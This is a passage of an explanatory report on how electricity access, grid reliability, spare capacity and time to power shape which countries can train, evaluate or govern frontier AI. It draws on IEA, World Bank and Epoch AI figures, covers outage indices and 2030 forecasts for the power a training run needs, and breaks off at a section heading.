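# Uneven electricity access and who can train, evaluate or govern frontier AI

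## Why AI development depends on electricity, and four ways to measure supply

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability at a given time. Most are currently large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies develop and run them in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, and the largest of these draw as much power as a city. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, power and money behind AI. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people have no electricity at home, and many grids fail often.

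Electricity shortages alone do not seem to explain why poorer countries are left out of AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, compared groups of countries in *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. Emerging and developing economies other than China have over two-thirds of the world's people and generate less than a third of its electricity, but they hold less than 10% of its data centre capacity. If data centre capacity were proportional to power generation, these countries would have perhaps three times as much as they do. Probably something besides electricity holds them back, and total generation is also the wrong thing to measure.

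### Inside an AI data centre

AI data centres do most of their work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Operators pack them tightly into racks. The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, and the power density of AI servers had already risen elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Nearly all of this power turns into heat. In modern sites, liquid coolant flowing through metal plates absorbs the heat and transfers it to water, which releases it outdoors.

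Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs take only about 40% of a site's power. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses in the electrical equipment. Engineers therefore distinguish IT power, which the chips, servers and networking draw, from total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.25 needs 125 megawatts in total.

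Published figures use both IT power and total facility power, often without making clear which. Epoch AI uses IT power when it calculates that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, whereas announcements about grid connections normally give power for the whole facility.

### Power, energy and the world total

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a load of 1 MW uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) in an hour. A million MWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a 100 MW data centre at full load all year uses 876,000 MWh, or about 0.9 TWh. According to the IEA, a site of that size uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. The IEA puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 MW and an AI-focused one at 100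 MW or more.

The IEA calculates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. That was about 1.7% of world consumption that year, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts at 28,600 TWh. AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, but it is the fastest-growing part. Consumption in AI-focused centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole.

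The agency's projections for 2030 have been fairly stable. It projected 945 TWh in 2025 and raised this to 950 TWh in April 2026. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by one of the earlier report's reviewers, describes the change as marginal. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's World Energy Outlook raised the figure to approximately 1,000 TWh in November 2026, double the current level. According to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026), that figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already set out. The IEA said in April that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing had made faster near-term growth less likely despite booming investment, so the figure also doesn't measure how much computing companies would like to build.

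Data centres' share of electricity use can be far higher on a particular grid than the global 1.7%. According to the IEA, they use around 20% of Ireland's metered electricity and 25% of Virginia's, and over 10% in five other American states. A developer looking for a site has to deal with the local share.

### Training, inference and distance

AI companies use their chips mainly for training and inference. During training, software repeatedly runs a model on vast amounts of data, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

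Training a frontier model takes roughly as many calculations as a trillion chatbot replies. A recent training run involves around 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A reply takes about 10^14. Companies use hundreds of thousands of GPUs to finish training in a reasonable time. Even so, many runs now exceed 100 days, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply to a 100-word message on a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. The final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research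 and development. Much of the rest went to experiments and to models that nobody outside the company ever used.

During inference, users are waiting for a response. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds to every exchange, and congested networks add more. This delay is one reason inference is driving construction in and near cities, where the delay is short and network connections are good, according to McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads*. *The future of AI workloads* contrasts these sites with the large, dense campuses that training requires.

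Training doesn't have to happen near users, because nobody is waiting for an immediate response. A network delay of a twentieth of a second doesn't matter to a run that lasts 100 days, and the company can copy the finished weights to any data centre in the world. The developer can therefore put the site wherever power and a good fibre connection are available, even on another continent. In practice, many new AI sites have clustered near major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the American Midwest and South, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

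During training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and all the groups must regularly combine their results before continuing. Long links between chips slow this down, so companies have preferred to put a whole run in one place, which then needs a very large power supply. The power a frontier run requires has roughly doubled every year. Spreading a run over several sites would reduce the supply needed at each one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Spreading out a run would be of limited help to a country with a small grid. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a run split into ten blocks, each of which still needs about a gigawatt.

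How much AI computing can move in this way depends on how much of it is training, and estimates differ widely. McKinsey expects inference to overtake training by 2030, while Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites estimates that inference already makes up as much as 80–90%. The difference may be partly one of scope, since the first figure covers AI data centres and the second covers all computing power used for AI. Some inference could probably also follow cheap or plentiful power. Newer uses, in which a model reasons at length or works through a long task as an agent, can run for minutes or hours, so an extra 50 milliseconds hardly matters.

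### Four measures of electricity supply

Electricity access is the share of people or households with a connection, whatever its quality. A home with two light bulbs and a phone charger counts the same as one with electric heating. Access matters a great deal to someone who wants to use an AI system or learn to build one, but very little to a company planning a 300 MW data centre, because such a site gets its own line.

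Reliability is how rarely and how briefly supply fails at a connected site. Where outages are frequent, a data centre often needs costly backup systems, and the IEA observes that businesses in such places find it more appealing to host their computing overseas. Poor reliability therefore mainly adds cost. National averages can be misleading because they describe ordinary customers, while a big data centre normally connects at high voltage, upstream of the local lines where many faults occur.

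A new site also needs spare firm capacity, meaning generation and transmission that can serve a new large load at all hours without cutting off others. A surplus at a distant power station is useless if the lines are full. The size of the grid also matters. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 GW is about 5% of average load in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom. On those ratios, a 1 GW campus adds 3% to British demand and less than 0.2% to American demand.

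Spare capacity is somewhat flexible, because most grids are full for only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours at full load, and made those cuts at peak times, but adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The IEA recommends a similar arrangement called a "non-firm" connection, under which a site accepts occasional cuts to its supply in return for an earlier start.

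Time to power is the time from a project's approval until its first chips run on secured electricity. It depends on queues for grid connections, permits and deliveries of equipment such as transformers, and it can be long even in a rich country with an excellent grid. Some American developers have responded with behind-the-meter power, which is generation at the data centre's site that replaces a grid connection or supplies electricity until one is ready. Ostrovsky recounts that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. The IEA doubts that many others can repeat this. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, turbines are now scarce, and a site that relies on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% more generation than it needs to be safe. Only about a fifth of the American projects that the agency tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

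To see how far the measures can diverge, suppose a company wants to build a 300 MW training site in one of two hypothetical countries.

| | Arvela | Tamsi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity access | 100% of households | 55% of households |
| Reliability (average outages per customer) | 1 hour a year | 60 hours a year |
| Spare firm capacity at the best site | 40 MW | 500 MW |
| Time to power for 300 MW | 8 years | 2 years |

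Arvela is rich, and every home has a dependable supply. But the power lines into its industrial regions have no spare capacity, and dozens of projects are ahead of the company in the queue to connect. Tamsi is poor but has a hydroelectric dam that once served an aluminium smelter. Since the smelter closed, the substation and most of the dam's output have gone unused. If the company considered only the power available to it, it would choose Tamsi, although Arvela does far better on access and reliability.

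The dam could in principle supply Tamsi's unconnected homes instead, since three million households using an average of 100 watts each would need the same 300 MW. But these households lack local lines and the money to build them, and a data centre next to the dam would not provide either. It might even take power that the homes would later need. The IEA describes a real conflict of this kind in some Latin American and African countries, where remote communities face severe power scarcity while new data centres add to the competition for local supply.

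### Training, evaluating and governing

Training, evaluating and governing frontier AI depend on electricity in different ways. Training needs by far the most power in one place, so spare firm capacity and time to power should matter most for training.

Independent evaluation is the testing of a model by a body that did not develop it. Testers give the model tasks and study what it does. Running the model for these tests is inference, and testers can often do it over the internet using chips in another country. They need enough dependable electricity for an office rather than a data centre campus. They also need money for computing and, for many kinds of test, the developer's cooperation.

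Governing AI depends less on power supply than training or evaluating it does, because a state can regulate AI by several legal routes, some of which work without any data centre on its territory. The link is closest in compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres that provide its computing capacity, or "compute". A site that draws several gigawatts is hard to hide. Some people worry that spreading training over many smaller sites would make it harder for governments to track who can train a frontier model, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider this fear overstated. Many governments also want sovereign compute, which is AI computing that a state can direct or rely on through location, ownership, law or a mix of these.

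The question for each of these abilities is whether differences in electricity supply explain who has it and, if so, which of the four measures explains it. There are strong rival explanations. An AI data centre typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Ostrovsky points out that energy costs little compared with the hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. A shortage of the memory that AI chips require will probably last until at least the end of 2027, according to the IEA. Customers and laws also influence which countries get data centres. A map showing that data centres and good grids coincide would therefore prove little, since wealthy countries tend to have both. It is more informative to study countries that have spare power but no chips, or chips on order but no grid connection.

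## What statistics on electricity access and outages show

About 655 million people, or 8% of the world's population, had no electricity in 2024, according to *Tracking SDG 7*, which the World Bank (2026) released in June with the IEA and three other agencies. This yearly report tracks the United Nations' goal of affordable and reliable energy for everyone by 2030. Its chapter on electricity, *Access to Electricity* by ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme, reports that 563 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa. Nigeria has 87 million, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 85 million and Ethiopia 57 million, together more than a third of the world total. The lowest access rates are in South Sudan, at 5%, Chad, at 13%, and Malawi, at 16%.

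Far fewer people lack electricity outside Africa. *Tracking SDG7* (2026), an analysis of the same data by Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL), counts 54 million people without electricity in Asia, 13 million in Latin America and the Caribbean, 6 million in Oceania and practically none in Europe and North America. Asia accounts for 95% of the worldwide reduction since 2010. In sub-Saharan Africa the number barely changed, from 565 million in 2010 to 563 million in 2024, because the population grew almost as fast as access to electricity. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of people with electricity there rose by about 42 million a year and the population by 38 million.

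Most people without electricity live in rural areas. Worldwide, 98% of urban residents and 85% of rural residents have electricity. In sub-Saharan Africa the shares are 83% and 33%, and the number of rural people without electricity rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024. Another 95 million people without electricity live in the region's towns and cities. The rural and urban counts add up to about 20 million less than the regional total for people without electricity, so they are approximate.

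The world total is uncertain too. The IEA's *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025) gives a figure for 2024 that is 75 million higher than the one in Tracking SDG 7, which the IEA co-publishes. Part of the difference is probably due to what each counts as a supply. The IEA excludes solar lanterns and panels of up to 10 watts, while Tracking SDG 7 accepts supplies from 3 watts. The two also use different data. Tracking SDG 7 relies on utilities and household surveys, and a family that taps a neighbour's line may tell a surveyor that it has electricity although the utility has no record of it.

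Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues (2026), in *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025*, present the IEA's latest count of people without electricity, the first to use satellite images of night-time lights. Øvrebø (2026), in *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika*, reports that the worldwide total fell by 15 million to 720 million, and that sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 8 million of the fall, the region's best result since the agency began counting in 2000. A year earlier, the IEA had expected little change. The improvement may not last, because disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 has pushed up fuel prices. Bega (2026), in *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access*, reports the IEA's warning that high prices and shortages could slow further progress.

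### What counts as access

SDG 7 tracking classes each household as either having electricity or not. A household counts as having access if it reaches Tier 1 of the World Bank's Multi-Tier Framework, which grades household supply from Tier 0 to Tier 5. The table gives the minimum supply for each tier and illustrates what it could run, assuming that a laptop and router draw 50 watts and a desktop computer with a powerful GPU draws 600.

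| Tier | Power | Energy per day | Hours per day | Possible computer use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 W | 12 Wh | 4 | Most of one phone charge |
| 2 | 50 W | 200 Wh | 4 | Laptop and router for half a working day |
| 3 | 200 W | 1,000 Wh | 8 | Laptop and router for a full working day |
| 4 | 800 W | 3,425 Wh | 16 | GPU desktop for between five and six hours |
| 5 | 2,000 W | 8,219 Wh | 23 | GPU desktop for over 13 hours |

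The framework limits outages only in its top two tiers. A Tier 4 household can have up to 14 disruptions a week, and a Tier 5 household can have up to three, lasting less than two hours in total. The binary measure does not capture these differences. In principle, a country could reach 100% access with every household at Tier 1 and no public grid.

By a rough calculation, eliminating the access deficit, as Tracking SDG 7 defines it, would take less electricity than a single AI-focused data centre typically uses. If the 655 million people without electricity live in households of five, there are 131 million households. Giving each of them 12 watt-hours a day would require an average of about 65 MW worldwide, ignoring losses. An AI-focused data centre typically draws 100 MW.

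Some of the recent progress has come from off-grid solar, which between 2015 and 2023 brought electricity to an additional 20% of Kenya's population and more than 30% of Uganda's. ESMAP estimates that 449 million people worldwide have small solar systems at Tier 1 or 2, and that about 65% of them, or roughly 290 million, have no grid supply. But grid extensions and mini-grids provided nearly 90% of new connections in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, according to the IEA, whose count excludes the smallest systems.

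Between 2012 and 2024, the share of sub-Saharan Africans with electricity rose from around 30% to 50% on the IEA's figures, while average use in connected households fell by about a quarter. Tariffs in many countries rose faster than incomes, and newly connected households were often poor and continued to use little electricity for years.

Homes also account for only part of electricity use. SEforALL cites a proposed minimum of 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person per year, a level historically associated with lower-middle incomes. About 300 kWh of this would be used at home and the other 700 in workplaces, factories and public services, which the Multi-Tier Framework does not cover. A country's household access rate is therefore a very poor measure of its capacity to supply industry.

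### Outage frequency and duration

Utilities commonly summarise reliability with two indices. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the average number of interruptions per customer in a year. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the average time per customer without power in that year.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 customers. A fallen tree cuts off 200 of them for three hours, and later a burnt-out transformer cuts off 50 for ten hours. SAIFI is (200 + 50) / 1,000, or 0.25 interruptions per customer. SAIDI is (200 × 3 + 50 × 10) / 1,000, or 1.1 hours per customer. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average length of an interruption, here 4.4 hours.

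Both indices give a steel mill and a small flat the same weight. Utilities usually leave out interruptions shorter than a few minutes, although an unprotected computer can crash within a fraction of a second. Some also leave out outages caused by severe storms. The figures depend on the utility's own records, which tend to be poorest where supply is worst, so much of the evidence on outages in poorer countries comes from surveys of businesses.

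The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys measure outages by interviewing managers of private firms. In surveys from 2006 to 2020, firms in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 10 outages a month lasting about six hours each, or about 60 hours a month, according to the Energy for Growth Hub, a research organisation that studies energy in developing countries. Another average from the same survey programme is 7.6 outages a month of 1.9 hours each, or about 14 hours. The choice of countries and years could explain much of this fourfold difference, and managers are also relying on memory. Neither regional average is a sound basis for planning a project.

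Country figures are more useful, though they have similar problems. The table lists ESMAP's access rates for 2024 beside older survey results compiled by the Energy for Growth Hub. Nigeria's access rate is an estimate based on a population of about 233 million.

| Country | People with electricity | Firms owning a generator | Outage time per year | Sales lost to outages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
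| Kenya | 77% | 66% | 11 days | 5.4% |
| Nigeria | about 62% | 71% | 190 days | 15.6% |
| Zambia | 54% | 27% | 7 days | 7.5% |
| Mali | 50% | 67% | 11 days | 8.8% |
| Mozambique | 37% | 29% | 4 days | 3.2% |

Of the five countries, Mozambique had the lowest access rate and the least outage time, while Kenya had the highest access rate and more than twice Mozambique's outage time. Data from five countries surveyed in different years can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that access is a poor stand-in for reliability. In Morocco, which has 100% electrification, 270 of 1,096 firms in a 2019 survey reported outages in the past year, and 23% called electricity a major or very severe obstacle, according to the Energy for Growth Hub.

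Outage statistics can also go out of date quickly. The same compilation gives South Africa two days of outages a year, which doesn't fit its recent history. AmCham South Africa's *Africa’s electricity demand surged in 2025* reports a marked improvement in 2025, when the country had 161 consecutive days of power after better grid maintenance and repairs to coal-fired stations.

Firms can avoid some of the losses from outages by using generators. About 54% of firms in sub-Saharan Africa use one, which provides around a third of their electricity. In Ghana, outages added up to about 33 days a year, and firms lost 15.8% of sales. Nigerian firms lost slightly less, despite nearly six times the outage time. A likely reason is that 71% of them own a generator, compared with 52% of firms in Ghana. *Underutilized Potential*, a World Bank working paper covering 137 low- and middle-income countries,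 estimates that outages cost firms $82 billion a year in sales, and that generating their own electricity costs them $64 billion.

### Installed and available power in Nigeria

Nigeria's outages partly reflect the gap between its installed capacity (what its power stations would produce if every unit ran at full rating) and the electricity it can deliver. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) reports, citing an earlier source, that only a quarter of this capacity is available.

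Gorsky attributes the shortfall to constraints in generation, transmission and distribution. A power station may lack gas or need repairs, the high-voltage lines may be too weak to carry its output, or the local network may be unable to deliver it. These constraints have different consequences for a data centre. If plants lack fuel, there is no surplus to buy, but if the lines are the bottleneck, a working plant may have output it cannot sell, some of which a data centre next door might use. The national ratio does not separate these two cases, so it can show that Nigeria has a serious power shortage but not whether a particular site has spare firm capacity.

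### The size of the whole system

A large data centre needs either a large electricity system around it or a large supply of its own. Ethiopia's generating capacity is about 9,500 MW, according to Gorsky. One planned campus in Texas, Vantage's Frontier, would take 1,400 MW, or about 15% of that. Giving Tier 1 access to all 57 million people in Ethiopia who lack electricity would barely change this proportion.

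Seychelles and Mauritius are the only sub-Saharan countries that reached universal access between 2010 and 2024. Seychelles has little more than 100,000 people, and a 100 MW data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, so one such site would use more than all the homes in the country. South Africa has about 4% of the continent's people but uses a quarter of the continent's electricity. It is therefore a much more plausible place for a large new load than Seychelles, despite its lower access rate and recent blackouts.

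Electricity use per person is a better guide to prosperity than access is, but it can mislead in the same way. Norway uses more than ten times as much electricity per person as India, but India's system is more than ten times as large. SEforALL puts renewable generating capacity at 1,249 watts per person in developed countries, 405 in developing countries and 43 in sub-Saharan Africa. Comparable figures for total capacity are less common. The renewable figures leave out coal, gas and nuclear plants, so they understate the supply of countries that depend on them, but they suggest that the gap in generation is far wider than the gap in access. Neither total nor per-person capacity measures how much power is spare.

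### How much these figures can explain

None of these statistics measures the supply that a large industrial customer could negotiate. In Mozambique, for example, the Mozal aluminium smelter drew around 900 MW for two decades over dedicated high-voltage lines from South Africa, while most Mozambicans had no electricity. A siting team that ruled out Mozambique because of its low access rate would have missed a supply big enough for several AI data centres.

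Household access to electricity also varies too little among richer countries to explain where frontier AI comes from. Tracking SDG 7 found access deficits in 94 countries, which leaves about a hundred with none. Companies in only two of those, the United States and China, train nearly all frontier models.

Worldwide, electricity access and AI computing would undoubtedly correlate. Africa has the lowest access rates and, according to Gorsky, less than 1% of global data centre capacity. But income affects both. About 75% of countries with universal access achieved it only after reaching upper-middle or high income, and ESMAP describes early electrification as largely a by-product of industrialisation and growth.

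A better test would compare countries with similar incomes but different amounts of spare power, or follow one country as its supply improves. South Africa, which has been recovering from blackouts, could be used for the second approach. But a rise in data centre construction there could reflect the worldwide AI boom, so it would also need to be compared with countries where supply didn't change. The published access and outage figures aren't detailed enough for this, because they rarely cover individual substations and the business surveys are often many years apart.

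### Effects on people who work with AI

Access and reliability affect individual researchers more directly. Using a model over the internet takes little electricity locally, and Tier 3 is enough for a day's work on a laptop under the assumptions in the tier table. A Tier 1 solar system counts as access but can barely keep a phone charged.

To see how outages interrupt work, suppose a researcher works 170 of the 730 hours in a month and power cuts fall evenly across day and night. She would be without mains power for about 14 working hours a month at the higher of the two regional averages, 60 hours of outages, and for a little over three at the lower. A charged laptop would keep running through many of these cuts, but the router or the nearest mobile mast may fail at the same time.

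The effect of a power cut also depends on what is running. A chatbot conversation can usually resume afterwards, but someone training a model on a desktop computer loses all progress since the last saved copy. Renting computers in a distant data centre avoids this loss, but it costs extra and makes the researcher more dependent on the internet connection.

Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) reports that many places in sub-Saharan Africa have power cuts several times a day, and that unstable signals often interrupt sessions with AI tools in suburban and rural areas. One gigabyte of mobile data can cost 2% to 10% of average monthly income in many countries. Small solar panels can run lamps and phones but can't continuously power a high-performance computer, so running a local model offline often isn't a solution. This journalistic account of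 the obstacles is credible, but it covers AI users in general and doesn't measure how much time researchers lose. Universities in large cities may have generators and better connections than most users.

High upfront fees and the cost of wiring a home keep many households off the grid even where it reaches their community. In Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, only 31% to 38% of households in such communities have a grid connection. The IEA's *Lack of capital presents a major impediment to universal electricity access* also finds that high costs often keep electricity from low-income households where connections are available. In Zambia in 2018, 94% of the richest fifth of households had electricity, compared with 7% of the poorest fifth. A professor in Lusaka is therefore likely to have power at home, while a talented student from a poor rural family probably doesn't.

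City dwellers can have electricity problems that access rates don't show. ESMAP notes that many households in poor urban areas share a meter with a landlord or buy from an informal reseller, which can make electricity less available and less affordable. The vast majority of primary and secondary schools in sub-Saharan Africa also have no internet connection, according to a UNESCO finding cited by Global Voices, so many potential researchers have little chance to use AI tools before university.

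## Engineering estimates of how much power training needs, and how steady

Access and outage statistics describe the supply that households and ordinary firms get. To judge whether a supply is good enough for training, engineers can estimate how much power the chips need and how well a training run tolerates outages.

### From chips to megawatts

The power that a training site needs is the product of three numbers:

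Facility power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × PUE

A GPU's power rating covers only part of the power a server draws per GPU. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many developers used for the frontier models of 2024 and 2025, is rated at 700 watts. A standard server with eight H100s also contains processors, memory, fans and network cards, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1,275 watts per GPU.

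*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 H100s, the sort of system a government might buy for its universities and agencies. The chips fill 128 servers, which draw 10.2 kW each, or 1.31 MW of IT power in total. In a hot climate, an ordinary computer room might have a PUE of 1.80, so the whole facility would need 2.35 MW. A new building run by a hyperscaler, a company with very large cloud data centres, might have a PUE of 1.20 and need only 1.57 MW for the same chips. These figures are approximate because they assume that servers always draw their maximum power, which they rarely do, but leave out network switches and storage.

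In 2024, Epoch AI used a figure of 1,700 watts per H100 in a large, efficient data centre, including all overheads. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of that year, in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which would draw 27 MW at that rate. By simple proportion, the 1,024-GPU cluster would need about three years for the same run, and nearly eight years for a run of 10^26 calculations. Almost any country could supply the 2.35 MW for such a cluster, and researchers could use it to adapt existing models or train small ones, but it is far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

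### The forecast for 2030

OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on a cluster that drew about 22 MW, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained on one with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. These estimates come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the American power industry. The paper forecast in August 2025 that the largest single training run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

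The forecast rests on a simple relation between yearly growth factors:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

A training run with four times as many calculations needs four times the power, unless it lasts longer or its chips do more work per watt. In recent years, the number of calculations per run has grown about fourfold a year, while runs have become 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient each year. Power should therefore have grown 2.27 times a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)), close to the roughly 2.2 times that EPRI and Epoch AI found when they looked at power directly.

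The projection to 2030 assumes that compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It also assumes that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year and that training runs will lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. The lower efficiency figure continues the trend in chips, and the higher one adds a further doubling over five years as developers switch to less precise numbers, which take less energy to process. With compute growth held at 4.2, power demand would grow each year by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.20 × 1.52), or 2.3, under the most favourable assumptions and 4.2 ÷ (1.10 × 1.33), or 2.9, under the least favourable. Repeatedly sampling all three factors from their ranges gave a central estimate of 2.6 and a range of 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, power demand would reach 4 to 16 GW after a little under five years of such growth.

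Slower growth in run length is the main reason this forecast is steeper than the past trend. At 26% growth a year, runs of about 100 days would reach 400 days within six years. By then a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. An earlier analysis cited in the white paper put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months.

The table compares these loads with national electricity systems. It uses generating capacity for the United States (from EPRI) and Ethiopia (9,500 MW, from Gorsky), but peak demand for New Zealand and the Netherlands (as cited by Epoch AI). Countries normally have more generating capacity than peak demand, so the New Zealand and Netherlands columns somewhat overstate the burden.

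| Load | Ethiopia (capacity 9.5 GW) | New Zealand (peak demand 7 GW) | Netherlands (peak demand 19 GW) | United States (capacity 1,300 GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024-GPU cluster, 2.35 MW | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| Frontier run of early 2025, 100 MW | 1% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| 1 GW | 11% | 14% | 5% | 0.08% |
| Largest run of 2030, low end, 4 GW | 42% | 57% | 21% | 0.3% |
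| Largest run of 2030, high end, 16 GW | 168% | 229% | 84% | 1.2% |

In early 2025, any of these countries could have managed the load of a frontier run. If the forecast is right, by 2030 Ethiopia and New Zealand will be unable to power one, and the Netherlands will find it very difficult. Most countries' grids would then be too small for frontier training, however reliable they were. Even in the United States, that much power is hard to supply at one site. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said in 2024 that 5 GW would "take some work".

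### How the forecast has held up

There are good reasons to doubt the upper end. The three growth factors affect each other. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute instead of buying more chips, and power demand would then grow more slowly too. Developers also disclose little about their runs, so the compute trend relies on outside estimates. The forecast doesn't model limits on power supply in any detail, and Epoch AI says it is unsure whether so much growth is feasible by 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast 6 GW, which is within the range, but that forecast extrapolated many of the same trends, so it adds little independent support.

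Data centres built since the forecast provide a partial check on it. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of the forecast range of 2.2 to 2.9. It also found that computing capacity at the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an efficiency gain of just over 40% a year, which fits the chip trend. Some agreement is expected, because Epoch AI works out some sites' power from their chips.

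The largest site in November 2026 was Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At a PUE of 1.2, that is roughly 1.24 GW for the whole facility. The forecast growth rates imply that the largest training run at that date would need about 400 to 700 MW. This is compatible with the size of the site because a data centre often handles several jobs at once. A site's capacity shows that a large run is possible, but it is little evidence that anyone has carried one out.

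Construction plans point to slower growth after 2026. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. The largest site's IT power would then have grown from 1,037 MW in November 2026 to 2,263 MW about 18 months later, doubling every 16 months. At that pace, the largest site at the start of 2030 would have about 5.4 GW of IT power and draw about 6.5 GW in total. If IT power instead doubled every ten months from November 2026, the total would be about 17 GW. The slower path is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI leaves out projects that haven't started construction, and a fast builder could still finish one by 2028. Even so, the largest training run is more likely to fall in the lower half of the 4–16 GW range than near the top.

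### What a power cut does to a training run

The chips in a conventional training run have to combine their results before each new step, so if one stops, the rest stop too. To limit how much work is lost, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and the state of the run. After a failure, the operators repair or replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps that came after it.

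Hardware failures often interrupt training on large clusters, even on a perfect grid. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 150,000 chips, one would fail every three and a half minutes. A conventional run would spend 72% of its time on useful work, or 88% if the software could drop the group containing the failed chip and continue with the others. With 2.4 million chips, the shares fall to 18% and 40%. Frontier developers therefore have strong reasons to make recovery fast, however reliable the local electricity supply is.

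A grid outage is harder to work around because it stops all the chips at a site, and usually the cooling, at once. The table estimates the loss for a site with no backup power. It assumes that the software saves a checkpoint every half hour, so each outage destroys 15 minutes of work on average, and that restarting the cluster takes an hour. It applies these assumptions to the two averages for firms in sub-Saharan Africa from the World Bank's surveys, and to a hypothetical grid with a brief interruption every day.

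| Outages per month | Hours without power | Hours repeating work and restarting | Share of month lost | Length of a 100-day run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.6, lasting 1.9 hours each | 14 | 10 | 3% | 103 days |
| 10, lasting 6 hours each | 60 | 13 | 10% | 111 days |
| 30, lasting a few seconds each | Almost none | 38 | 5% | 105 days |

On these assumptions, even the worst of the three supplies would delay a frontier model by less than two weeks. Real losses could be greater, since sudden shutdowns can damage equipment and a very large cluster may take longer than an hour to restart. The thirty brief interruptions in the third row, which SAIDI and SAIFI would mostly exclude, delayed this run more than ordinary outages totalling 14 hours did.

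Brief interruptions are fairly cheap to prevent. Data centres normally have batteries that take over at once and carry the load for a few minutes while generators start. Supplying 100 MW for two minutes takes only 3.3 MWh of storage, but supplying it for six hours takes 600 MWh, so operators usually rely on generators for longer outages.

### What outages cost a company and a university

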